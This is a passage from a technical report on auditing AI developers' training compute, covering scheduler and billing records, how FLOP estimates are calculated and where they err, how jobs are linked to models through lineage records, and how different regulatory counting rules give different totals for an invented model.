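When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bill is the only one of these records that the developer does not produce itself. The bill lists the machine type, hours and price, so it can confirm how much hardware the developer had. It does not show which jobs ran on the machines, and a developer that owns its cluster has no such bill.

Companies often want to divide a bill among projects. AWS Labs' *GPU Cost Allocation from CUR* calculates an hourly cost per GPU and multiplies it by the GPU-hours recorded in Slurm. It takes the project name from Slurm's comment field. The total is based on the provider's measurements, but its division among projects is only as accurate as the researchers' comments, so an auditor should treat the total and the division as separate pieces of evidence.

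### How long the records last

Retention varies enormously, and the defaults do not follow any order of usefulness to an overseer. The table gives the usual periods.

| Record | Written by | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm job entry | Scheduler | Indefinite, unless the operator sets a limit |
| Slurm totals by account | Scheduler's database | Indefinite, with a separate optional limit |
| Finished Kubernetes Job | Kubernetes | Until someone deletes it or its timer runs out |
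| Kubernetes event | Kubernetes | One hour by default |
| Detailed telemetry | Monitoring software | Varies; Princeton University's *Generating Job Summaries* recommends several months or longer |
| HyperPod usage report | Cloud service | Up to 180 days by default; the customer can extend it |
| Training log | Training program | As long as the team keeps the files |
| Cloud bill | Cloud provider | Usually years, for tax and accounting |

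According to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the accounting database, Slurm never deletes job records unless the operator sets an age limit. Operators have practical reasons to set one. Ole (2025) wrote in a support request, *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, that such limits kept his site's database manageable, and that he had heard of software upgrades taking many hours at sites that stored batch scripts. The limit on job records also applies to those scripts, so an operator that shortens it to keep the database small will sooner delete the best evidence of what each job did.

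Slurm can save old records to ordinary files before deleting them, which would meet both needs with little overhead, but this option is off by default. If an operator turns it on without choosing a location, the files go into a directory for temporary files, which many systems clear when they restart.

Each account's usage total can outlast the records of individual jobs. After those records are purged, an auditor might be able to confirm that the research team used three million accelerator-hours in March but not see what jobs the team ran.

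Telemetry can lose detail in a similar way. Princeton's system takes 17 measurements at regular intervals while a job runs. When the job ends, it stores a short summary in a Slurm comment field reserved for administrators, and the university suggests eventually deleting the rest. The summary shows how much memory the job used and how busy the chips were, but the published examples contain no power readings. A developer that did the same would need to save its energy figures separately.

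### Jobs that are missing or look too short

Some computation never reaches the job history, or is hard to find there, even when everyone has acted honestly. In large training runs, the most likely cause is a restart. When a server fails, Slurm can requeue the job, which puts it back in the queue under the same number. Requeuing resets the submission time and creates a new record, and the standard query shows only the latest record. If the invented job had failed after 40 hours and then run for another 72, an auditor using that query would miss the first 40 hours, or 163,840 accelerator-hours. Slurm has an option to show every record and a field that counts restarts. If a researcher resubmits the job by hand, Slurm creates a separate entry with a new number and does not link it to the first.

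When an ordinary user runs the query, its other defaults limit the results to that person's own jobs on one cluster since midnight. Auditors should therefore ask for the exact query used to produce any export they receive.

Faults in the accounting system can also remove time from the history. If the database stops responding, Slurm's controller, the program that manages the job queue, holds job records until it recovers. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* warns that the controller starts to drop records if the outage lasts long enough to fill the space for them. Another fault leaves a job listed as running after it has stopped. Slurm's repair tool sets the job's end time to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times, and normally marks it as completed. A week-long training job could therefore appear to have finished the moment it started.

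Other work bypasses the scheduler. Someone with direct access to a server may be able to run a program without submitting a job, in which case Slurm creates no entry. Slurm also has a setting, "nojobs", that turns off job records but still lets the operator enforce limits on use. Nvidia tells users collecting job statistics to supply another identifier when work runs outside Slurm and has no job number. Usage reports in AWS's HyperPod include work that people started directly through Kubernetes without going through the service's quota system. Hardware telemetry can also capture work that bypasses the scheduler, since the measurements come from the chip.

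## Calculating training compute from job records

A complete job history shows how many accelerators a developer reserved and for how long. Converting that into a number of operations also requires the chips' peak speed and the share of it they achieved, which the scheduler does not record. The European Commission allows any method of estimating compute and describes two in its guidelines. The hardware-based method starts from the number of accelerators and the time they were used, while the architecture-based method starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data, so it needs no job records.

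### The hardware-based estimate

An accelerator with a peak speed of H operations a second, running at a share U of that peak, performs H × U operations every second. Multiplying by the number of seconds, L, and the number of accelerators, N, gives the Commission's formula for training compute:

C = N × L × H × U

| Term | Meaning | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of accelerators | Scheduler record, if the operator tracks accelerators |
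| L | Seconds of use | Scheduler record (start and end times) |
| H | Peak speed in operations a second | Manufacturer's data sheet, for the right chip and number format |
| U | Average share of peak speed achieved | Training log or telemetry |

The number of accelerators often changes during a long run. When it does, the Commission applies the formula to each period with a constant number and adds the results. The next table shows this calculation for an invented run on H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. The first period is the 72-hour job from the earlier examples.

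| Period | Accelerators | Hours | Accelerator-hours | Utilisation | Compute (10²³ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 72 | 294,912 | 40% | 4.20 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 120 | 983,040 | 41% | 14.35 |
| 3 | 6,144 | 48 | 294,912 | 36% | 3.78 |
| Total | | 240 | 1,572,864 | | 22.33 |

The run used about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer who multiplied the average of the three chip counts (6,144) by 240 hours would undercount the accelerator-hours by 6%, because the largest allocation also lasted the longest.

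Accelerator-hours already combine N and L, so if a ledger lists them for each model, only H and U remain to be found. The Commission uses this method in its example of an image-generation model that took 200,000 accelerator-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. It assumes a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ operations, just above its threshold for a general-purpose model. With the same accelerator-hours but 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10²², below the threshold.

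For a mixture of chips, the Commission uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works only if every chip runs for the whole period. If 1,000 H100s run for 30 days and 1,000 A100s run for only the first three, averaging over the whole month would overstate the total by about 26%, even if both types ran at the same utilisation. Calculating each type separately is safer, but the scheduler may not have recorded which type a job used, as the University of Chicago's records showed.

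### The architecture-based estimate

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter (another name for a weight) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

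C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Repeated text counts each time. One of the Commission's examples had only 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times, so D was about 10 trillion.

The multiplier changes when a job does something other than ordinary training. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues use both multipliers to estimate the compute for one fine-tuning stage of Tülu 405B, which the research institute Ai2 built on a Llama model. They count six operations per parameter per token for the model being trained and two for a frozen reference copy. With 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the stage used about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original Llama model.

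Generating training data can also take most of the computation. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer who counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the computation. The hardware-based method would include the search automatically if the developer had attributed those jobs to the model.

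For sparse models, P should count only the parameters used for each token. The Commission offers its formula only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. With the active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for 17 trillion training tokens. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is 31 times as much and well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

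The formula also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. The compute attention uses per token grows with the length of the text. For a standard design, it adds a fraction roughly equal to the text length divided by twelve times the width of the model's layers. The Commission gives a similar test in a footnote, but compares the text length with the total number of parameters instead of the width. This is probably a mistake, because almost any language model would pass the test as written, even if attention made up a large part of its compute.

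### Llama 3.1 both ways

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published every figure needed for the two calculations, which few developers do. Meta released the model in July 2024, and it is now well behind the frontier.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, the largest model is dense, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based estimate is therefore

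6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which matches the total that Meta reports.

The accelerator-hours come from Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (a public summary of a model) that covers the whole family. It gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At full speed, those hours would amount to

(3.084 × 10⁷) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

In the paper, Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the training texts. This puts the hardware-based estimate between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵, or 10% to 25% above the other one.

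Attention probably explains part of the gap. The model's layers are 16,384 units wide, so attention increases compute by about 4% at the usual text length of 8,192 tokens, but by about two-thirds at the 131,072 tokens that Meta used late in training. Only about 5% of the training tokens came from that late stage. Erben and colleagues allow for this in a more detailed calculation and get 4.06 × 10²⁵.

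Lost time probably explains most of the rest. Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training. The utilisation figures presumably cover only the time when training was running, whereas the accelerator-hours seem to include restarts and other delays. Using the 41% that Meta reports for ordinary texts on 16,384 chips, and assuming a tenth of the time was lost, gives 4.05 × 10²⁵. The near-perfect match must be partly luck, because Meta gives only a lower limit for useful time and the model card doesn't make clear whether the hours include fine-tuning.

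A developer can avoid this second problem by averaging U over exactly the hours it counts in L. A single reading isn't enough, because utilisation changes during a run. For example, Meta found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips.

### The wrong kind of utilisation

Meta's figures are for model FLOP utilisation, the useful operations performed as a share of the chips' theoretical peak. In a benchmark guide for the same Llama model, Nvidia calculates this by multiplying the operations needed for one training sequence by the number of sequences in a training step, then dividing by the step's duration, the number of GPUs and each GPU's peak speed. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20% to 60%.

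Most cluster dashboards also show a different measure called "GPU utilisation". Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page of programming documentation, defines it as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) was executing. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a guide to cluster-monitoring software, uses the same definition. A kernel that used only a fraction of the chip's circuits could therefore keep this figure at 100%.

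During a large training run, this figure can easily exceed 90%. If Llama's dashboard showed an average of 95% and someone used that as U, the estimate would be 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, more than twice the correct figure and above California's threshold. This mistake is easy to make because the Commission also calls U "GPU utilisation" and does not say which kind it means.

Nvidia's "graphics engine activity" and the "Real Utilization" figure on the Kempner Institute's dashboard also measure busy time, not operations. An overseer would do better to ask for the speed achieved, in operations per second per chip, which is H times U. Meta's paper gives this too, at 380 to 430 trillion. The speed has to come from the same kind of work as the accelerator-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta more than doubled its throughput when generating candidate answers for fine-tuning by managing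 the chips' memory better. The same number of accelerator-hours therefore produced more than twice as much text after the change, which a utilisation figure from pretraining would not have shown.

### Peak speed and number formats

Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format, so a cluster that switches to FP8 can reach a legal threshold in about half the time. The scheduler does not record the format. If a developer changes the format partway through a run, each part needs its own value of H.

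Data sheets are another source of error. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a German university's computing service, lists 1,979 trillion operations a second for BF16 as well. According to a note on the page, this is the speed "with sparsity", a technique for skipping parameters that are set to zero, and the ordinary speed is half as high. The 1,979 figure is therefore correct for ordinary FP8 training but double the correct figure for BF16. The page also lists a PCIe version of the H100 that is about a quarter slower than the SXM version, so an inventory that lists only "H100" may not be precise enough.

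A wrong value of H doesn't affect the result if the developer used the same value to calculate U, because the errors cancel. The result can be wrong when H and U come from different people. For example, if a developer reports 41% of the BF16 peak and an auditor multiplies it by 1,979 trillion, the result will be twice as high as it should be.

Models that replace most multiplications with simple additions are a harder case. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier of six in the architecture-based formula could fall to 0.16 for one such design. But they derive this figure from energy measurements, and a model can use less energy without performing fewer operations. The Commission's rule counts an addition the same as a multiplication, so such a large reduction seems hard to justify.

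### Shared chips and repeated work

When several processes share a chip, the hardware measurements may not show how much each one used. One process might be training a model in a 16-bit format while another runs a finished model in FP8. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which tends to overestimate the total. They think sharing is rare in frontier training because large models need most of a chip's memory. It is probably more common in small experiments, where adding up job records could also count the same accelerator-hour twice if two records each list the whole chip.

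Operations that are repeated to save memory should not count towards the total. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results called activations, which it needs again for the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers sometimes discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets developers leave out the repeated operations, and model FLOP utilisation already excludes them. Tensor-core activity includes them, so an auditor who used it to estimate U could overstate the total by up to a third.

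This was not a problem for most of Llama's training, because Meta had freed enough memory to train on texts of 8,192 tokens without recalculating activations.

### What a comparison can reveal

The Commission measures its 30% margin of error from the developer's estimate. The architecture-based estimate for Llama, 3.8 × 10²⁵, allows a range of about 2.7 to 4.9 × 10²⁵, which includes all the hardware-based results above. The margin matters more near a threshold, where a developer could estimate 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10²⁵ and so required notification.

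The two estimates for Llama agree more closely than most. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database, for models whose developers had disclosed enough to use both methods. The estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 may still both be within the Commission's margin, because the true figure may lie between them.

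Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and regulators to use an average. They recommend the geometric mean in the body of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex, though the two means are almost identical for a gap of this size. Averaging is reasonable when both estimates are slightly off, but it is a poor response to a clear mistake. If Llama's hardware-based estimate used the dashboard's 95%, the geometric mean would still be about 6.3 × 10²⁵, far too high.

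It is better to find the cause of the gap. A hardware-based estimate that is much higher than the token-based one may include work that the token count leaves out, such as reinforcement learning, or may use the wrong value of H or U. A much lower estimate suggests that job records are missing, such as those for earlier attempts of a job that Slurm requeued.

Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had not complied. That is a very lenient threshold for suspicion. Using all of Trinity Large's parameters would produce a gap that large, but using the dashboard's utilisation figure or losing half the job records would not. They report that honest estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, so a regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation of any larger gap.

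The two estimates are also not fully independent, because model FLOP utilisation is itself calculated from the model's design and the number of tokens processed each second. If a developer multiplies it by the peak speed, the number of chips and the training time, the chip figures cancel out and only the architecture-based estimate remains. The two results then agree even if the token count is false. The comparison tests something only if the accelerator-hours come from the scheduler and utilisation is measured separately.

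Accelerator-hours are useful even without a trusted figure for U. At 20% to 60% utilisation, Llama's 30.84 million hours correspond to between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations in BF16. The whole range is above the EU threshold and below California's, so a regulator could have applied both tests without knowing the model's size or the amount of training data. If Meta had used FP8, the top of the range would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁶, and the regulator would have needed a better figure for U to apply California's test.

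None of this would catch a developer who left the same training stage out of both the job list and the token count, because both estimates would be too low and would still agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations. To find the missing stage, an auditor would need evidence from outside the developer's records, such as a cloud provider's data.

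## Deciding which jobs belong to a model

The calculations so far started from a list of jobs, and drawing up that list is often harder than the arithmetic. The invented Slurm job described earlier had "atlas-2-pretrain" in its comment field and performed about 4.2 × 10²³ operations. If pretraining Atlas 2 took 6 × 10²⁴ operations in total, this job did 7% of the pretraining and none of the later stages.

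A model's weights may pass through hundreds of jobs, each a reservation of machines, on several clusters. Developers can keep lineage records that link a model to the checkpoints, datasets and jobs it came from. Engineers already save some of this information for their own purposes. The AI company Reflection explains in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the checkpoints for its model Beam record how far a run has got through the training data, so that a restarted job can continue from the same place. An overseer would want this information kept after the engineers have finished with it.

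### One run, many jobs

Long training runs stop and restart often. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B was interrupted 466 times, about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of those interruptions and attributed about 78% of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 accelerators over 21.9 days and had to recover the run 103 times.

Requeued and resubmitted jobs appear in Slurm's history, but some restarts may leave no entry of their own. Reflection's Kubernetes-based scheduler can restart a program in place without necessarily creating a new entry. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of runs.

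Failures also waste computation. Suppose a training job fails at step 10,400 and its last checkpoint is from step 10,000. The next job has to repeat 400 steps, and only its version of those steps ends up in the model. The scheduler entries show that both jobs ran, but not that the second repeated part of the first. A lineage record could show this by listing, for each job, an identifier shared by every attempt at the run, the checkpoint the job started from, and its first and last steps. An auditor could then put the jobs in order and see which work the developer kept.

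The amounts can be large enough to matter. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, about 4.5% of the steps computed in the training run were replays or rollbacks for debugging. Reflection reports a broader measure called goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time spent on steps that stayed in the final training history. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days, with a goodput of 77%. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, so multiplying the full 21.9 days by the 6,144 accelerators would attribute to Beam about 250,000 accelerator-hours that belonged to other work. Restarts and repeated steps took roughly another 3.3 days. Goodput does not separate waiting from repeated training, so an overseer could not calculate from it alone how many operations the failures wasted.

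A run can also spread across several clusters. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) explains that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. The groups worked on different batches of data and kept their copies of the model synchronised. If each site keeps its own job history, the run will look like several smaller ones, and two unrelated jobs at different sites may have the same number. Linking the records requires a common run identifier and a list of the clusters with the job numbers on each.

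Reinforcement learning is harder to trace, because most of the chips involved may not be training anything. Reflection's main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 accelerators for roughly four weeks, or about 7 million accelerator-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's pretraining took. For every accelerator updating the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running it to produce attempts at tasks. An auditor who selected only the jobs labelled "training" would miss about 80% or more of the campaign's accelerator-hours. The share of operations missed could be quite different, since chips often run less efficiently when they generate text.

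The two groups of machines may also leave little evidence that they worked together. Reflection's inference servers copied new weights from the memory of the training machines without waiting for a saved checkpoint, so an auditor looking for a checkpoint file that both jobs had opened might not find one. A useful lineage record would list, for each inference job, the versions of the weights it ran, the training run that received its output, and the times. Reflection also resized the training side into five configurations during the campaign. Its report describes these as one "training lineage", so its engineers evidently kept track of the connection.

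Some of the inference came from a different model. Reflection could have a separately served "judge" review attempts that had passed automated checks and reject any it found unsatisfactory. A developer could use one judge for several training runs at once. It would then need to divide the judge's accelerator-hours among the runs, perhaps in proportion to the number of tokens processed for each, but the scheduler does not record those token counts.

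Developers might also split a run to stay below a threshold, though *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could probably detect this.

### Shared and merged checkpoints

Pretraining is expensive, so developers often build several models from the same pretrained checkpoint. Suppose the developer of Atlas 2 also builds a coding model and a customer-service model from Atlas 2's pretrained checkpoint. The table gives the compute for each in units of 10²⁴ operations, excluding synthetic data for now.

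| Model | Shared pretraining | Its own later training | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Coding model | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Customer-service model | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Sum of the three | 18 | 6.5 | 24.5 |

Each total is correct, but adding the three counts the pretraining three times. It happened only once, so the cluster performed only 12.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The sum for all of a company's models can therefore exceed what its clusters could have done, without any error or dishonesty. It can also fall well short, since some jobs contribute to no model.

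The job records in this case do not identify the parent of each checkpoint. At best, a saved batch script gives the location of the file a job started from, which someone may since have moved or overwritten. A better record would include a digital fingerprint of the weights, calculated from the file's contents, and the number of the job that produced them. An auditor could then start with a released model, trace its parents back to the start of pretraining, and collect every job on the way. Counting each job once would give the model's total. To compare all three models with the cluster, the auditor would combine their job lists and remove duplicates before adding up the jobs' compute.

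The European Commission's guidelines treat all work after pretraining as part of the same model. Read literally, this rule could make Atlas 2 and its two siblings a single model with a total of 12.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That total is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although each model is below it separately. But the guidelines also tell developers to count the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training the coding model did not contribute to Atlas 2's. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute is more lenient. If several variants of one pretrained model exceed a threshold, the brief would have the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

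Merging creates the opposite problem, because the merged model has several parents. In the simplest method, a developer averages the weights of two or more checkpoints. Meta averaged checkpoints from the end of Llama 3's pretraining, and during fine-tuning it averaged models it had trained on different data or with different settings.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the unique compute behind a merged model. If three successive checkpoints from one run took 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations to reach, their average would count as 6.0 × 10²⁴ rather than the sum of 17.7 × 10²⁴, because each later checkpoint includes the work behind the earlier ones. If the developer averaged Atlas 2 with the coding model, the total would be the shared 6 plus the 2.5 and 3 unique to each, or 11.5 × 10²⁴. The merged model would exceed the threshold even though neither parent did and the averaging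 itself took almost no computation. Erben and colleagues accept that such a total overstates how much merging improves a model.

Erben and colleagues are less strict about combining existing models into a mixture-of-experts model. Under their rule, a developer that combined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, would count only the compute of the largest, or 10²⁵. The Commission tells developers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build in, which would give 10²⁶ if the ten models shared no training. Erben and colleagues recognised that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but had seen no evidence that this was likely to become common. The Commission's approach seems safer, and a developer that keeps a list of parent checkpoints could apply it with little extra work.

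### Data made by another model

The hardest jobs to find may be those that finished before anyone had planned the model. Suppose one team uses an older model to write millions of worked programming problems in January. In September, the Atlas 2 team finds the dataset and adds it to its training mix. The January jobs ran under another team's account and looked like ordinary inference. The September job's entry may contain the dataset's location, but it doesn't identify the January jobs, and the cluster software may have deleted their records by then.

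The developer can supply this link by attaching a record to the dataset. The record would need to identify the model and checkpoint that generated the text and the jobs that ran them. It would also need to include how much text those jobs generated, how much the team kept, and whether the data is public.

A team can generate much more text than it keeps in the dataset. For Llama 3's fine-tuning data, Meta typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and used another model to select the best one. Suppose the January team's generator had 400 billion parameters, all active. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating 2.5 trillion tokens would take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the team kept one token in twenty, the finished dataset would contain 125 billion tokens, and calculating the compute from its size would give only 10²³ operations.

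If the data came from outside the company, the developer may not be able to get the compute figures. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset built with 17 models, many of them closed, whose makers had not disclosed their compute. A developer that buys private synthetic data would need a record from its supplier, and current contracts may not require one.

In one form of distillation, an older model (the teacher) gives a newer one (the student) its probabilities for every possible next token instead of just a finished text. The teacher's inference may then run alongside the student's training, but the training that produced the teacher may be much older and larger.

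Whether about 7 million accelerator-hours count toward Beam's training could depend on a single entry in a lineage record, the final model's starting checkpoint. Those hours went to the large reinforcement learning campaign, which trained an "expert" version of the model for coding and other agentic tasks. Reflection then used distillation to merge several experts into one model. If the final model started from that expert's weights, the campaign is part of its own training. If it started from an earlier checkpoint and learned only from the expert's probabilities, the campaign is the training of a teacher, which most counting rules leave out.

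A record this important needs some protection from later changes. In *Part II* of a study of hardware for verifying AI development, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing software to credibly record how a model was trained. The software uses a protected area of the hardware to produce evidence of what code ran, and this evidence would be difficult to fake.

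### Four rules for what to count

Lineage records can show how a job contributed to a model, but someone still has to decide whether the job counts toward the model's compute total. The EU AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Four sets of guidance are based on different ideas of what the compute total is for.

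For the cumulative total that determines systemic risk, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions that may change as the technology does. For its lower threshold, which identifies general-purpose models, it counts only compute that contributed directly to updating the weights. A developer may therefore have to calculate two different totals for the same model.

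Erben and colleagues propose a rule that developers could apply to new techniques. A computation counts if it directly updated the final model's weights or produced training material that depended on the model's current state. The rule includes a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, because they reflect what it can do at that moment. It excludes an ordinary synthetic dataset, which a developer could reuse for another model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act, which lists synthetic data generation by name.

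The Frontier Model Forum focuses on what went into the final weights. If a developer trained several models separately, combined them and then trained the result further, the Forum would count them as one model and include all their compute. If the models only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a safety filter, it would count each separately. Its guidance does not mention synthetic data or the samples used in reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap because developers now spend so much on both.

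Casper, Bailey and Schreier start by counting everything the project spent. They want accounting rules that leave developers little room to game the total but do not discourage them from reducing risks.

#### Discarded samples

The Commission explicitly counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Erben and colleagues cite varying rejection rates as a reason to leave synthetic data out, since two identical examples could have taken very different amounts of compute to produce.

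The Commission has the better argument here, because selecting from many attempts is often what makes the data useful. But its rule lets developers leave out failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard. A team that keeps one sample in a hundred has to count the compute for all hundred, while a team that keeps none may not have to count any of it. The jobs could look identical in the scheduler's history, so the dataset record has to show whether anyone used the output.

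The Commission also excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, reasoning that developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. This is reasonable for text collected from the web, but less so when the developer generated the data itself and knows which jobs produced it.

#### Teacher models

The Commission leaves out the compute used to train a teacher or auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues would count a teacher's inference when it provides probabilities for a particular student, but would not count the teacher's training. They argue that there is no reliable way to work out how much of that training compute turned into better data for the student.

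Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles would count the compute used to train a private teacher model toward its student's total. A student can acquire abilities from its teacher that its own training compute would not have given it, so a small distilled model can look much less significant than it is if the teacher's training is left out.

It is hard to decide which earlier models to count. If Atlas 2's total includes its teacher's compute, and the teacher learned from an earlier model, the total should presumably include that model's compute as well. After a few generations, every model's total would include most of the company's past training, and the totals would be of little use for comparing models. Reporting the teacher's compute on a separate line would probably be more informative, because a regulator could see it without having to treat it as the student's.

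#### Failed experiments

All the guidance except Casper, Bailey and Schreier's leaves out failed experiments. The Commission excludes work that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues compare such work to a contribution to the field's general knowledge.

A compute threshold meant to identify capable models can reasonably leave out failed jobs, but deciding which jobs failed is harder. To exclude an abandoned branch, a developer should be able to show that no released model descends from it or was trained on its output. If another team trains a model on that output a year later, the compute used to generate it becomes relevant to the new model, so the developer has to keep records of abandoned branches too.

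#### Safety work

The Commission does not count evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, because they only diagnose problems. This is sensible, since a developer close to a threshold should not have a reason to test less. The Commission does count training a model to behave safely, because it updates the weights.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's exception for reducing risks might exempt safety training. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting it because it is often difficult to separate from training that improves capabilities, and may itself improve them. For example, training a model to refuse harmful requests usually goes together with training it to answer harmless ones. An exemption would also depend on a label the developer chose. Counting safety training and listing it separately seems simpler.

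### One job history, several totals

The table applies the four sets of guidance to a fuller account of Atlas 2, again in units of 10²⁴ operations. The teacher is the older model that generated Atlas 2's synthetic data.

| Work | Amount | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Steps lost to failures | 0.5 | 0 | Unclear | 0 | 0.5 |
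| Reinforcement learning updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning samples | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Unclear | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | 0 | 2 | Unclear | 2 |
| Training the teacher | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Failed experiments | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 34 | 8.5 | 10.5 or 11 | 7 to 10.5 | 34 |

The EU's threshold is 10 in these units. Atlas 2 is below it under Erben and colleagues' proposal, above it under the Commission's guidelines, and could be on either side under the Forum's guidance. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's principles give four times Erben and colleagues' total, mostly because of the teacher. The Commission's 30% margin of error covers uncertainty in measuring the right quantity, so it can't resolve differences between totals that measure different quantities.

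It is unclear under the Commission's guidelines whether lost steps count. Repeated work adds nothing to the model's capabilities, but the hardware-based method starts from the accelerators' total time in use, so it includes the lost steps unless someone deliberately removes them. In this example the result is above the threshold either way.

The 8.5 also assumes that all the reinforcement learning samples fed into updates. Erben and colleagues would let a developer exclude output that never did. They would also excuse developers from tracking minor operations in detail if these together made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for them. The samples are about 18% of the 8.5, so the developer might not have to itemise them and could arrive at 7. A 20% allowance is generous near a threshold, because a model that took 12 × 10²⁴ operations could have a declared total just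 above 9.6 × 10²⁴.

The Commission's exception for public data has a similar effect. If the developer published the synthetic dataset, the total under the guidelines would fall from 10.5 to 8.5, but Atlas 2's training and capabilities would be the same.

The wider totals also require older records. To support 8.5, the developer needs the job history of Atlas 2's own training, including the inference servers. To support 10.5, it also needs the record of a dataset that another team made months earlier. To support 34, it needs the full history of the teacher and of experiments that nobody expected to need again. A regulator that adopts a broad counting rule would have to make developers keep these records from the start, because developers could not reliably reconstruct them once a model was close to release.

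## Tracking models used inside the company

A developer can start using a model as soon as training produces a workable checkpoint. It may use the model internally for months before release, or never plan to release it. An overseer would want to know which unreleased models are running, since when, at what scale, for whom and with what permissions. Scheduler records can show timing and scale fairly well, but the rest depends on records that engineers keep for security, billing and debugging.

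To make a model available to staff, a developer usually starts a serving job, which loads a checkpoint and answers requests until someone stops it. A model registry, a catalogue of saved models and their versions, should identify the checkpoint. A request log can record the time, sender and number of tokens processed for each request, and the developer can total the tokens by team. Access logs record which people and programs opened which systems.

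| Question | Best record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which unreleased models are running? | Serving jobs matched to the model registry | Researchers may run a checkpoint that nobody registered |
| Since when? | Start time of the earliest serving job | Restarts create later entries, and a model can already be using tools during training |
| At what scale? | Accelerators held by serving jobs; token counts | A small deployment can still matter |
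| For whom? | Request logs and token counts by team | Shared accounts hide the individual user |
| With what permissions? | Permission settings and access logs | Access logs show only the permissions that someone used |

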